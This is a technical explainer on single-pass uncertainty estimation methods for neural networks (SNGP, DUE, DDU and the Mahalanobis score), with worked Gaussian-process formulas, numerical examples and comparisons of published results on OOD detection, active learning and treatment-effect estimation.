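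A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. At any finite set of inputs, the function's values have a joint normal distribution, and a kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. A common choice is the unit RBF kernel with length scale ℓ:

k(x, x′) = exp( −‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²) )

Function values are strongly correlated at nearby inputs and almost independent at inputs many length scales apart. Under the prior, before any data are observed, every value has mean 0 and variance 1.

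Observations y with noise variance σ_n² change these numbers. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, give the standard formulas for a new input x*:

mean = k*ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k*

The matrix K contains the kernel values between training inputs, and the vector k* contains those between x* and each training input. The subtracted term in the second formula is the reduction in uncertainty due to the training data.

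With one observation and a noise variance of 0.1, the matrix is the single number 1.1, and the variance is 1 − k²/1.1. At the observed input, k is 1 and the variance is 0.09. Half a length scale away, k is 0.88 and the variance is 0.29. At one length scale the variance is 0.67, and at three it is 0.9999, almost exactly the prior value. The mean also returns to its prior value. If the observed value is 2, the predicted mean is 1.60 at half a length scale and 0.02 at three length scales.

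These figures are latent variances, so they measure epistemic uncertainty about the function itself. The variance of a new measurement would also include the noise variance of 0.1 at every input, which is aleatoric.

Three obstacles prevent using a Gaussian process directly on images. Distances between pixel values mean little, so SNGP and DUE apply the kernel to features h(x) instead. The formulas require inverting a matrix with one row per training example, which for CIFAR-10 would have 2.5 billion entries, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of examples. The formulas also assume normally distributed noise, which class labels do not have.

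### SNGP: random features and a Laplace approximation

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SNGP, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process. SNGP constrains the hidden layers of an ordinary network with spectral normalisation and replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process.

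The approximation begins with random Fourier features. The layer transforms the feature vector h into D new numbers:

φ(h) = √(2/D) · cos(W h + b)

The program draws the entries of W from a standard normal distribution and those of b uniformly between 0 and 2π, then leaves them fixed. Liu and colleagues used D = 1,024 for images. The inner product φ(h)ᵀφ(h′) is close to the RBF kernel with ℓ = 1. This is because a product of two cosines splits into the cosine of the difference of their arguments and the cosine of the sum. The random offsets in b make the sum terms average to zero. The difference terms have the form cos(w·(h − h′)), and for normally distributed w their expected value is exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2). With 1,024 features, the typical error for two distant points is about 0.03.

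This turns the Gaussian process into a linear model. The logit for class k is φ(h)ᵀβ_k, where β_k is a vector of 1,024 trainable weights with a standard normal prior. The matrix to invert is now 1,024 × 1,024, regardless of the number of training examples.

The second step is a Laplace approximation, which replaces the true posterior over the weights with a normal distribution centred on their trained values. Training uses the usual cross-entropy loss, and the curvature of the loss then gives the inverse covariance:

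Σ_k⁻¹ = I + Σ_i p_ik (1 − p_ik) φ_i φ_iᵀ

Here p_ik is the predicted probability of class k for training example i, and φ_i is that example's vector of random features. The program can accumulate this sum during the last pass through the training data. The variance of the class k logit for a new input x is φ(x)ᵀ Σ_k φ(x).

Suppose 100 training examples share the same features and the network gives each a probability of 0.5. Each contributes 0.25 to the sum, so the variance there falls from 1 to 1/(1 + 25), or 0.04. If the network instead gives each a probability of 0.99, each contributes only 0.0099 and the variance falls only to 0.50. An input far from all the examples has random features nearly at right angles to theirs, so its variance stays close to 1. The variance therefore depends on both the distance from the data and the network's confidence on nearby examples.

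The last step turns the mean and variance of the logits into probabilities. The exact answer would average the softmax over the normal distribution, which has no closed form. One solution is to draw random logits from the distribution, apply the softmax to each draw and average. Liu and colleagues did this with ten samples in 2020. In the 2022 journal version, Liu and colleagues used a mean-field approximation instead, which needs no samples:

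p = softmax( logits / √(1 + λ · variance) ), with λ usually π/8

In experiments, the two approaches performed similarly. The formula works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input. For two classes with logits 4 and 0, the leading class gets a probability of 98% with no variance, 97% with a variance of 1 and 71% with a variance of 50. The scale of the variance therefore affects calibration, and the journal version sets it by minimising log loss on held-out data. Far from the data, the mean logits also approach zero, so the probabilities become nearly equal even without the correction.

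The choice of score affects how well SNGP detects OOD inputs. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so it gives the same confidence, 88%, for logits of 5 and 3 as for logits of 2 and 0. The 2020 experiments used a score that retains their size, the Dempster–Shafer metric:

u = K / (K + Σ_k exp(logit_k))

Here K is the number of classes. The score is 0.01 for the first pair and 0.19 for the second. In the journal version, Liu and colleagues trained SNGP with a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN as the OOD set. They obtained an AUROC of 0.960 using confidence and 0.984 using the Dempster–Shafer score.

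Mukhoti and colleagues point out that the uncertainty in SNGP's mean-field probabilities cannot be separated into aleatoric and epistemic parts. A flat prediction could come from an ambiguous image with logits near zero or from a large variance.

SNGP handles many classes more easily than DUQ does. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it reached 76.1% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for the ordinary network, and its ECE on the unmodified test images was 0.013, compared with 0.032.

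### DUE: a deep kernel with inducing points

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, introduced DUE, or deterministic uncertainty estimation. DUE builds on deep kernel learning, which applies a standard kernel to the output of a neural network f:

k_deep(x, x′) = k( f(x), f(x′) )

The network's weights become parameters of the kernel, and training adjusts them together with the length scale and the other settings of the Gaussian process.

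To keep the computation small, DUE summarises the training data with m inducing points. These are artificial inputs, and DUE places them directly in feature space. For each output, training learns a normal distribution over the function's values at these points, with mean vector m_u and covariance S. Predictions depend on the training examples only through the inducing points and the learned distribution. With kernel matrix K_Z between the inducing points and kernel vector k_Z to a new input, the standard formula for the latent variance under a unit kernel is

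variance = 1 − k_Zᵀ K_Z⁻¹ (K_Z − S) K_Z⁻¹ k_Z

In the earlier example, placing one inducing point at the observed input and setting S = 0.091 turns the formula into 1 − 0.909 k², which is the same as 1 − k²/1.1. This reproduces the exact answer for one observation, including the return to the prior. The approximation can be exact when there are as many inducing points as training examples. When the number of inducing points m is much smaller than the number of examples n, computation grows as m²n instead of n³.

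Training maximises a quantity called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO = Σ_i E_q[ log p(y_i | f_i) ] − KL( q(U) ‖ p(U) )

The first term, an average over the learned distribution q, is larger when the function values f_i explain the labels y_i well. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the learned distribution of the values U at the inducing points differs from its prior. The ELBO is never larger than the log marginal likelihood, the log probability that the whole model assigns to the training labels before fitting.

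The complete training procedure is:

1. Run 1,000 randomly chosen training examples through the untrained network to obtain their features.
2. Group these features into m clusters with the k-means algorithm and place the initial inducing points at the cluster centres.
3. Set the initial length scale to the average distance between pairs of these features.
4. For each mini-batch, apply spectral normalisation, compute the features, evaluate the Gaussian process and calculate the ELBO.
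5. Use its gradient to update the network, the kernel settings and the inducing points together.

The two earlier methods closest to DUE, SV-DKL and GPDNN, were harder to train. Both first trained the network with an ordinary output layer. SV-DKL also placed its inducing points on a grid, and GPDNN compressed the features to 25 dimensions. DUE is trained from scratch and uses all 640 features of a Wide ResNet. It also extends spectral normalisation to the batch normalisation layers, which van Amersfoort and colleagues found could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12. SNGP does not constrain these layers.

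Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 95.56% with ten and 95.49% with 1,000, a difference within the random variation between runs. A plot of the learned features shows the inducing points among the class clusters, so in this case they resemble DUQ's centroids.

### Whether the deep-kernel objective rewards feature collapse

Van Amersfoort and colleagues argue that deep kernel learning needs a distance constraint because its own training objective encourages feature collapse. The argument starts from the log marginal likelihood for regression, which is, apart from a constant:

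log p(y) = −½ log |K + σ_n² I| − ½ yᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ y

The first term, with the log-determinant, is the complexity penalty, and the second measures the fit to the data. Ober and colleagues considered kernels with a trainable scale, so that K = σ_f² K̂ and the noise variance is σ_f² σ̂². Setting the derivative with respect to σ_f² to zero gives

σ_f² = (1/N) yᵀ (K̂ + σ̂² I)⁻¹ y

Substituting this into the data-fit term gives −N/2 for N examples, whatever the kernel. Differences between trained models can therefore come only from the complexity penalty, which splits into (N/2) log σ_f² and ½ log |K̂ + σ̂² I|. Ober and colleagues argued that σ_f can't shrink much, so the main way to improve the objective is to reduce the determinant. The determinant is small when the rows of the kernel matrix are nearly identical, and a flexible network can make them so by mapping many inputs to the same features.

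Ober and colleagues' experiment with 200 one-dimensional data points fits this account. The data-fit term settled near −100, the predicted −N/2, and the learned kernel gave almost perfect correlation between all inputs. The resulting curve was jagged and extrapolated wildly. The same network overfitted less when trained with ordinary squared error. They also found that mini-batch training and a fully Bayesian treatment of the network reduced overfitting.

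In *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025), Wilson, Hu and colleagues, who introduced deep kernel learning under that name in 2016, dispute the step that sets σ_f aside. They argue that the term (N/2) log σ_f² itself measures data fit, because the formula for the optimal σ_f² depends on the labels and on every other kernel setting. They add that the original argument would also apply to an ordinary RBF kernel, since a very long length scale makes the determinant small, but ordinary Gaussian processes do not usually learn nearly straight lines.

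A calculation with two training examples shows that each side is partly right. The kernel value between the examples is ρ, σ̂² is fixed at 0.01, and σ_f² takes its best value in each case. The table gives the log marginal likelihood without its constants.

| Kernel value ρ | Determinant | Objective, labels 1 and 1 | Objective, labels 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 1.43 | −1.43 |
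| 1 (identical features) | 0.02 | 2.65 | −2.65 |

Collapse shrinks the determinant by the same amount whether the labels agree or differ, but it improves the objective only when they agree. When they differ, σ_f² has to grow so much that the objective gets worse. Wilson and colleagues are therefore right that the determinant alone does not decide the outcome. However, the objective still improves when the network discards differences between examples with the same label, which is why the extractor that kept only x₁ could no longer recognise (1, 1000) as unusual.

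Applying the argument to DUE on images requires further assumptions. The determinant involves only training examples, so any effect on OOD inputs is indirect. The −N/2 result is for regression with normal noise, while image classification uses a softmax. The ELBO approaches the marginal likelihood only with enough inducing points. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether collapse occurs in practice and whether the constraint prevents it.

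### Testing the constraint on CIFAR-10

Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained SV-DKL and GPDNN on CIFAR-10 with two feature extractors and measured how well predictive entropy separated CIFAR-10 test images from SVHN images. GPDNN with the constraint and the simplified training procedure is essentially DUE.

| Output layer | Extractor | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | VGG-19, unconstrained | 0.498 ± 0.001 | 93.6% |
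| GPDNN | VGG-19, unconstrained | 0.876 ± 0.004 | 93.7% |
| SV-DKL | Wide ResNet, spectral normalisation | 0.959 ± 0.001 | 95.7% |
| GPDNN (DUE) | Wide ResNet, spectral normalisation | 0.958 ± 0.005 | 95.6% |

Without the constraint, SV-DKL's uncertainty estimates were no better than guessing even though it classified almost 94% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, so good accuracy is no evidence of good uncertainty estimates. The two unconstrained results differ by 0.378 with the same extractor, so the details of the output layer can matter a lot.

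The experiment does not isolate the effect of spectral normalisation, because the network type also changes. VGG-19 has no residual connections, and the Wide ResNet is also more accurate. A fair test would compare Wide ResNets with and without spectral normalisation. In the DUE paper, an ordinary softmax Wide ResNet scored 0.932, already above both VGG-19 models, which suggests that the network type explains part of the difference.

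SNGP's ablations do make this comparison, for the random-feature version of the Gaussian process. On the two-moons data, the uncertainty of a 12-layer residual network with a Gaussian-process layer but no spectral normalisation still depended largely on the decision boundary. With normalisation, it closely resembled the uncertainty of an exact Gaussian process. On images the benefit is less clear. In the journal version, Liu and colleagues trained Wide-ResNet-28-10 models on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN as the OOD set. The AUROC was 0.964 ± 0.006 without normalisation and 0.960 ± 0.004 with it, compared with 0.946 for the ordinary network. Nearly all of the improvement came from the output layer. With CIFAR-100 for training, normalisation raised the mean AUROC from 0.835 to 0.846, about half a standard deviation.

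The 2020 version found a larger effect with the same type of network. Liu and colleagues reported that normalisation raised AUC-PR on SVHN from 0.976 to 0.990 and reduced ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.029 to 0.018. The AUC-PR result used the Dempster–Shafer score, so it is not directly comparable with the later AUROC. But the ECE results also differ, since ECE in the journal version was 0.017 both with and without normalisation.

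Normalisation helped more on a language task, in which a BERT model had to recognise requests outside the 150 services it had learned. AUROC rose from 0.941 to 0.969. Liu and colleagues normalised only one layer near the output because they found that BERT's pretrained features already preserved distances well.

The published image models also do not meet the condition of the theorem for residual blocks, which requires a limit below 1. SNGP used a limit of 6 for its Wide ResNet because smaller values reduced accuracy, and DUE used 3. The strong results in the table therefore support the combination of residual network, normalisation and Gaussian process, but they do not show that a bi-Lipschitz guarantee is responsible.

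### Random features against inducing points

The two approximations behave differently as the training set grows. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DUE and SNGP on a one-dimensional regression problem with a gap in the middle of the data, first with 1,000 points and then with 1 million. DUE's uncertainty in the gap was similar in both cases. SNGP's uncertainty there was high with 1,000 points, but with 1 million it was as low as on the data.

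SNGP's variance can become small even far from the data because it uses a fixed number of random features. Its output layer is a linear model, and enough varied data determine all of its weights precisely, which makes the variance small for every input. With more random features, this takes more data, but it still happens for any finite number. An inducing-point model keeps the original kernel, so the kernel values fall to zero away from the inducing points and the variance returns to the prior.

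SNGP may have less of this problem in practice than the example suggests. Van Amersfoort and colleagues computed the covariance by summing over all the data, so the inverse covariance grows with the size of the training set. The 2020 image experiments instead used a moving average over mini-batches, with a weight of 0.999 on the old value. Its size depends on the batch size and not on the number of training examples, so it should not shrink the variance in the same way. However, the variance then no longer reflects how much data the model has seen.

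Liu and colleagues ran a similar regression problem in reply and found a fault in the variational inducing-point approximation. An exact Gaussian process returned to a mean of zero away from the data, and the random-feature version followed it closely, with some periodic ripples. The variational version did not return to zero, and its predictions far from the data depended on where the inducing points were. This fault concerned the mean, whereas SNGP's concerned the variance. Liu and colleagues said they were not trying to show that random features were better. They added that newer variational methods might fix the problem. DUE also learns a constant prior mean, so its predictions need not return to zero.

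The results on the two toy problems favour inducing points when the variance must remain meaningful on very large datasets. They do not show which method works better on images, where the features and their dimension are very different from those of a one-dimensional problem.

### Predicting treatment effects

DUE also works for regression, which DUQ's one-against-all loss does not allow. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested it on estimating how a treatment affects individual people, using data from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP). The dataset has about 750 examples and includes the true effect for each, so they could measure the error.

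The model predicts the conditional average treatment effect, the difference between a person's expected outcomes with and without treatment. It can estimate this effect reliably only if its training data include similar people in both the treated and untreated groups. Otherwise, the uncertainty should be high and the system should defer the decision to an expert.

The feature extractor processes a person's characteristics once. DUE then appends a 1 for treatment or a 0 for no treatment to the resulting features and uses the Gaussian process to predict the outcome in each case. The mean of the difference between the two outcomes is the estimated treatment effect, and the variance of that difference is the uncertainty.

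The experiment removed a share of the cases, chosen either at random or by highest uncertainty, and measured the root mean squared error on the rest. One version of the data had an added shift between training and test inputs. The results are averages over 1,000 trials. TARNet is a standard neural network for estimating treatment effects, and DKLITE is another deep-kernel method.

| Method | IHDP, 10% deferred at random | IHDP, 10% deferred by uncertainty | Shifted IHDP, 50% deferred at random | Shifted IHDP, 50% deferred by uncertainty |
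|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUE | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.63 | 1.05 |
| Ensemble of five TARNets | 1.14 | 0.76 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| TARNet with Monte Carlo dropout | 1.10 | 0.76 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| DKLITE | 1.74 | 1.34 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

DUE had the lowest error in every column. On the original data, its uncertainty was also the most useful for choosing which cases to defer. Deferral by uncertainty cut its error by 47% relative to random deferral, compared with 33% for the ensemble and 31% for dropout. On the shifted data, the reduction was 36% for DUE but 45% for dropout, so DUE's lead came from better initial predictions rather than better ranking of the doubtful cases. The dropout figures come from an earlier paper, so differences in implementation may also have contributed.

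### Where DUE still draws samples

DUE needs only one pass through the feature extractor, but its classifier also requires sampling. According to the DUE paper, after the forward pass the program draws 32 samples from the Gaussian process, applies the softmax to each and averages the probabilities. The uncertainty score is the entropy of this average. Gillis and Trappenberg instead list DUE among methods with a closed-form prediction, and they list SNGP under both sampling and closed form.

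As with SNGP, the reason is that the average of a softmax over a normal distribution has no closed form. An independent implementation in lightning-uq-box has the same structure. Its *Source code for lightning_uq_box.uq_methods.deterministic_uncertainty_estimation* (2023) builds DUE from general deep-kernel classes and adds spectral normalisation. The module for those classes, *Source code for lightning_uq_box.uq_methods.deep_kernel_learning*, imports a softmax likelihood and a variational ELBO from GPyTorch, a library for Gaussian processes.

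For ordinary regression, DUE needs no samples, because the Gaussian process gives the mean and variance directly. The treatment-effect experiment computed the mean exactly but used samples to estimate the variance of the difference between the two latent outcomes. This variance could also have been computed exactly, because the outcomes are jointly normal and the variance of their difference is Var(f₁) + Var(f₀) − 2 Cov(f₁, f₀).

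The samples take little compute because they involve only the small output layer, but they make the classifier's score slightly random. If the probability of a class varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 32 samples has a standard error of 0.035. Two inputs with similar uncertainty can therefore swap ranks between runs. The samples could also help separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because their disagreement gives a mutual information, as it does for the members of an ensemble. The published score uses only the predictive entropy, which mixes the two.

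## DDU: a density fitted to the features of a trained classifier

DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) keeps the ordinary softmax classifier. After training, it fits a simple probability density to the features of the training data and uses the density at a new input's features to measure how familiar that input is. Mukhoti and colleagues designed it to test whether DUQ and SNGP need their special output layers once a constraint prevents feature collapse.

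### The procedure

1. Train a residual network with a softmax output layer, using cross-entropy loss and spectral normalisation.
2. Run the training set through the trained network once and collect the features z = h(x) from the last convolutional layer.
3. For each class c, compute the mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c of its features, and its share π_c of the training examples.
4. For a new input, compute the features and the softmax probabilities in one forward pass.
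5. Compute the density q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c), where N is the normal density, and the softmax entropy.
6. If the density is below a threshold, flag the input as OOD. Otherwise, return the prediction, with the entropy as its aleatoric uncertainty.

A model with one normal distribution per class is called Gaussian discriminant analysis. Fitting a mixture of Gaussians usually takes an iterative algorithm, because the component that produced each point is unknown. Here the class labels identify the component, so step 3 only involves averages and needs no OOD data or further training.

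The threshold also comes from the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues describe it as a 99% quantile, which makes sense only if it means the density that 99% of the training points exceed. Their pseudo-code reverses the inequality, so it would flag inputs with high density instead of low density.

DDU also makes two small changes to the network. Some residual blocks halve the image resolution, and the usual shortcut around them keeps one pixel from each two-by-two patch, so changes in the other three do not affect its output. DDU averages the four pixels instead. It replaces the ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. Both changes make the features more sensitive to the input, although averaging still discards differences within a patch.

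### Reading density and entropy together

Suppose the feature space has one dimension and two equally common classes, with means −2 and 2 and variance 1. The density is then

q(z) = ½ N(z; −2, 1) + ½ N(z; 2, 1)

If the softmax layer has learned the correct class probabilities for this mixture, three points give the following results.

| Feature z | Density | Probability of the leading class | Entropy | Interpretation |
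|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 99.97% | 0.004 bits | Familiar and clear |
| 0 | 0.054 | 50% | 1 bit | Familiar but ambiguous |
| 8 | 0.000000003 | Almost 100% | Almost 0 bits | Unfamiliar |

About 99% of points drawn from this mixture have a density above 0.013. The density at 0 is well above that threshold, so the point counts as familiar, and its entropy shows that it is ambiguous. The density at 8 is about four million times lower than the threshold, yet 8 would be the most trustworthy of the three points if judged by entropy alone.

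Density alone is not enough either, because it is also 0.054 at z = 3.62, on the outer edge of the second class, where the class is not in doubt. Only the entropy distinguishes that point from z = 0. Since clear and ambiguous inputs can have similar densities, density poorly predicts which familiar inputs the classifier will get wrong.

The order of the two checks matters because aleatoric uncertainty is defined only where data can occur. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that the class probability is a ratio, p(y | x) = p(x, y) / p(x). If an input has zero probability under the data-generating distribution, this ratio is 0/0, and there is no true label distribution whose entropy the softmax could estimate. If the probability is tiny but not zero, the ratio is defined, but the training data contain almost no evidence about it.

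DDU handles this example correctly because the classes overlap. With means of −4 and 4, the density at 0 would be 0.00013, and DDU would wrongly flag the ambiguous point as OOD. Ambiguous training examples make this error less likely, since their features widen the fitted distributions towards the gap between the classes.

### Why one score cannot do both jobs

Mukhoti and colleagues show that a single network's softmax entropy can be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for ambiguous ones, and that the way ensembles behave makes this unavoidable for some networks. If half the members of an ensemble confidently predict one class for an unfamiliar input and half confidently predict another, but all of them predict 50% for each class on an ambiguous input, the averaged predictions are equally uncertain. Each member alone, however, is more certain about the unfamiliar input.

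The general argument uses the fact that an ensemble's predictive entropy is the sum of its mutual information and its expected entropy, which is the average of the members' entropies. If two inputs have similar predictive entropy but the first has clearly higher mutual information, the first must have lower expected entropy, so at least one member must give it lower entropy than the second. There may be only one such member, and the argument does not apply when the predictive entropies are very different.

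This problem rarely shows up on standard benchmarks. CIFAR-10 and MNIST contain few ambiguous images, so high entropy on these datasets usually indicates an unfamiliar input.

The fitted mixture also defines class probabilities, so it could in principle replace the softmax. Mukhoti and colleagues argue against this because good class probabilities maximise log p(y | z), a good density maximises log q(z), and a mixture with one component per class generally cannot do both. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a spectrally normalised Wide-ResNet-28-10, over 25 runs. The mixture was almost as accurate as the softmax layer (95.88% against 95.97%) but less well calibrated, with an ECE of 4.12% against 2.23%. Keeping the softmax and the mixture separate also lets users recalibrate the softmax by temperature scaling without changing the density.

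### The Mahalanobis method

The idea of fitting Gaussians to a trained classifier's features is older than DDU. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed a mean for each class but a single covariance matrix Σ for all of them. Their confidence score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

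M(x) = max_c −(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

This distance measures each direction relative to how much the features normally vary in it.

Their justification links Gaussian features to the softmax. The log density of class c contains the terms

−½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when we compute class probabilities. The rest is linear in z, like the logits of a softmax layer. The softmax therefore never uses the term that falls fastest far from the data, which equals −32 at z = 8 in the one-dimensional example.

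The derivation shows that Gaussian features with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier, but not that a softmax classifier must have Gaussian features. Lee and colleagues say only that its features might be Gaussian. As evidence, they report that choosing the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance matched the softmax accuracy of a ResNet-34. This result supports the Gaussian model near the class boundaries but does not test its density far from the class means.

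The plain score was only a moderate improvement, so they added two techniques. The first changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the confidence score, which helped separate familiar from unfamiliar images in their experiments. It needs a backward pass to find the direction and a second forward pass to score the changed image, so the full method is not single-pass. The second technique computes a score at several layers and combines the scores with weights from a logistic regression. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set.

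| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.899 |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 0.939 |
| With input perturbation | 0.983 |
| With several layers | 0.984 |
| With both | 0.991 |

Lee and colleagues chose the settings using 1,000 images from each dataset, including the OOD set on which they then tested. When they replaced the OOD images with adversarial examples, which are images altered to mislead the classifier, the AUROC of the full method fell from 0.991 to 0.955. With CIFAR-100 for training, it fell from 0.984 to 0.844. Much of the method's success therefore depended on having the unfamiliar data in advance.

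DDU uses none of these additions and reached 0.979 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, though with a larger network. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that the earlier method needed the extra steps because it did not constrain its feature space. The two results cannot confirm this because the networks and covariances also differ. An unconstrained Wide ResNet also did well with DDU's density. The effect of the covariances is clearer from an ablation, in which separate matrices gave significantly higher AUROC than a shared one except when SVHN was the OOD set, where the shared matrix was better.

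### Dirty-MNIST

Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, a dataset with many ambiguous images, to test whether DDU separates the two uncertainties. They used a generative model to encode digits as vectors, mixed the vectors of two digits and decoded the result into an image that resembles both. An ensemble of classifiers supplied several plausible labels for each image and helped to filter out images that looked like no digit. The training set combines 60,000 of these ambiguous images with the 60,000 ordinary ones from MNIST.

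They trained three networks on it and used the clothing pictures of FashionMNIST as the OOD set.

| Network | ECE on Dirty-MNIST | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 2.22% | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 2.11% | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 2.34% | 0.830 | 0.999 |

All three networks were about equally well calibrated, and their entropies separated digits from clothing about equally badly, because the clothing pictures had much the same range of entropies as the ambiguous digits. Their densities differed greatly. LeNet's density separated digits from clothing less well than its entropy did, while the ResNet's separated them almost perfectly. The test was favourable in one respect, because the training data included ambiguous digits, so the fitted Gaussians covered them.

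Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that density works only with a suitably constrained extractor, but the three networks differ in much more than the constraint. The 2025 paper *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* narrows the conclusion by fitting the same class-wise Gaussians to an intermediate layer instead of the last one. In a ResNet without spectral normalisation, this separated digits from clothing just as well as adding the normalisation did. It also worked in VGG-16, which has no residual connections, even though the density of its final features mixed the two datasets.

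VGG-16 therefore still has the necessary information in its middle layers but loses it later. Residual connections and spectral normalisation can preserve it for this pair of datasets, but reading an earlier layer also works. Lee and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, where lower layers often gave better scores than the final features. A user who reads an earlier layer has to choose which one, and this pair is an easy test of that choice because digits and clothing look so different.

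### Growing training sets

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows, but aleatoric uncertainty should not. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation, and ensembles of five networks, on increasingly large subsets of two datasets. The table gives averages over the test sets.

| Training data | Softmax entropy | Log density | Ensemble's mutual information |
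|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of Dirty-MNIST | 0.74 | −2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.048 |
| 2% of Dirty-MNIST | 0.66 | −7.9 × 10¹³ | 0.045 |
| 10% of Dirty-MNIST | 0.83 | −1,279 | 0.029 |
| 10% of CIFAR-10 | 0.32 | −1,715 | 0.457 |
| 20% of CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | −1,290 | 0.225 |
| 100% of CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | −325 | 0.048 |

Density rose with every increase in data, while entropy showed no trend. The negative log density correlated with the ensemble's mutual information, at 0.81 on Dirty-MNIST and 0.96 on CIFAR-10. Each correlation was computed from only three averages, so the consistent direction is better evidence than the size of the coefficients.

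The values near −10¹⁴ point to a problem with fitting the density to too few examples. One per cent of Dirty-MNIST is 1,200 images, or about 120 per class, but a ResNet-18 has 512 features. A covariance matrix computed from 120 examples has no variance in at least 393 of the 512 directions. The density is undefined unless the program adds a small constant to the variances, and its value then depends on that constant. If the constant is 10⁻¹⁵, for example, a deviation of 0.5 in one such direction lowers the log density by about 10¹⁴. With 10% of the data there are about 1,200 images per class, and the extreme values disappear. The number of examples is probably not the whole explanation, because 10% of CIFAR-10 is only 500 images per class and shows no such extremes. But log densities from small training sets do not measure uncertainty on a meaningful scale.

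### Active learning

Mukhoti and colleagues tested the separation with active learning, starting from 20 labelled MNIST digits. In each round they trained a ResNet-18 and added the five images with the highest uncertainty from an unlabelled pool, until they had 300 labelled images. The table shows how many labels each method needed to reach 90% test accuracy.

| Score for choosing images | Labels needed |
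|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 245 |
| DDU's feature density | 160 |
| Ensemble of three, predictive entropy | 185 |
| Ensemble of three, mutual information | 155 |

DDU needed 35% fewer labels than softmax entropy and nearly matched the ensemble's mutual information while using a third as many networks. On CIFAR-10, as the number of labels grew from 1,000 to 20,000, DDU also beat softmax entropy and was competitive with the ensemble.

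The next pool had only 1,000 ordinary digits among 60,000 ambiguous ones. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while softmax entropy never exceeded about 50%. DDU and the ensemble's mutual information clearly outperformed DUQ, SNGP and the density of a VGG-16. DDU also outperformed the ensemble's predictive entropy.

An independent test found much less benefit. In *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ran active learning on CIFAR-10 and two numerical tabular datasets from OpenML. They compared DDU's density with its aleatoric uncertainty score on CIFAR-10 and with its total uncertainty score on the tabular datasets. They also trained an ordinary network on examples chosen at random and on examples chosen by margin, the gap in probability between the two most probable classes, with the smallest gaps chosen first. The table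 gives test accuracy averaged over all rounds.

| Dataset | DDU, density | DDU, total or aleatoric score | Random choice | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenML 6 (letters) | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.934 | 0.959 |
| OpenML 156 (synthetic) | 0.693 | 0.839 | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.794 | 0.815 |

Density had the lower mean of the two DDU scores on every dataset, and on OpenML 156 it was far worse than choosing at random. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is useful because it is high near the class boundaries, where new labels help the model most. Lack of data may also have hurt the density on OpenML 156. According to the detailed protocol, those runs started with 100 labels for five classes and ended with 1,600, while the network's last hidden layer had 1,024 units. But OpenML 6 had the same shortage, and density still beat random choice there.

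The two studies are compatible. Over 98% of the images in the Dirty-MNIST pool were ambiguous, which puts any score that responds to ambiguity at a heavy disadvantage. Density is valuable when a pool contains many examples that remain ambiguous even after labelling. In a pool with fewer such examples, entropy or margin may work as well or better.

### Whether one Gaussian per class is enough

Mukhoti and colleagues concede that normalising flows or other flexible models might estimate the density better. They prefer Gaussians because these can be fitted without iterative training and already gave better results than DUQ and SNGP in the paper's OOD tests. They also expect simple densities to remain useful as datasets grow and feature extractors improve, since better features can be modelled with a less flexible density.

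Their experiment on semantic segmentation supports this view. They treated each pixel as a data point and fitted one Gaussian per class, regardless of position. This was reasonable because features of the same class, even at distant positions in the image, were much closer together than features of different classes. On the Pascal VOC photographs, DDU beat softmax entropy, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of three on all three measures of how well uncertainty matched errors. In one photograph, density was low over a large patch that the network had misclassified, while entropy was high only along the edges of objects. *OCCUQ* (2025) extends the procedure to three dimensions, with one feature vector for each small cube of space that a model must label as occupied or free.

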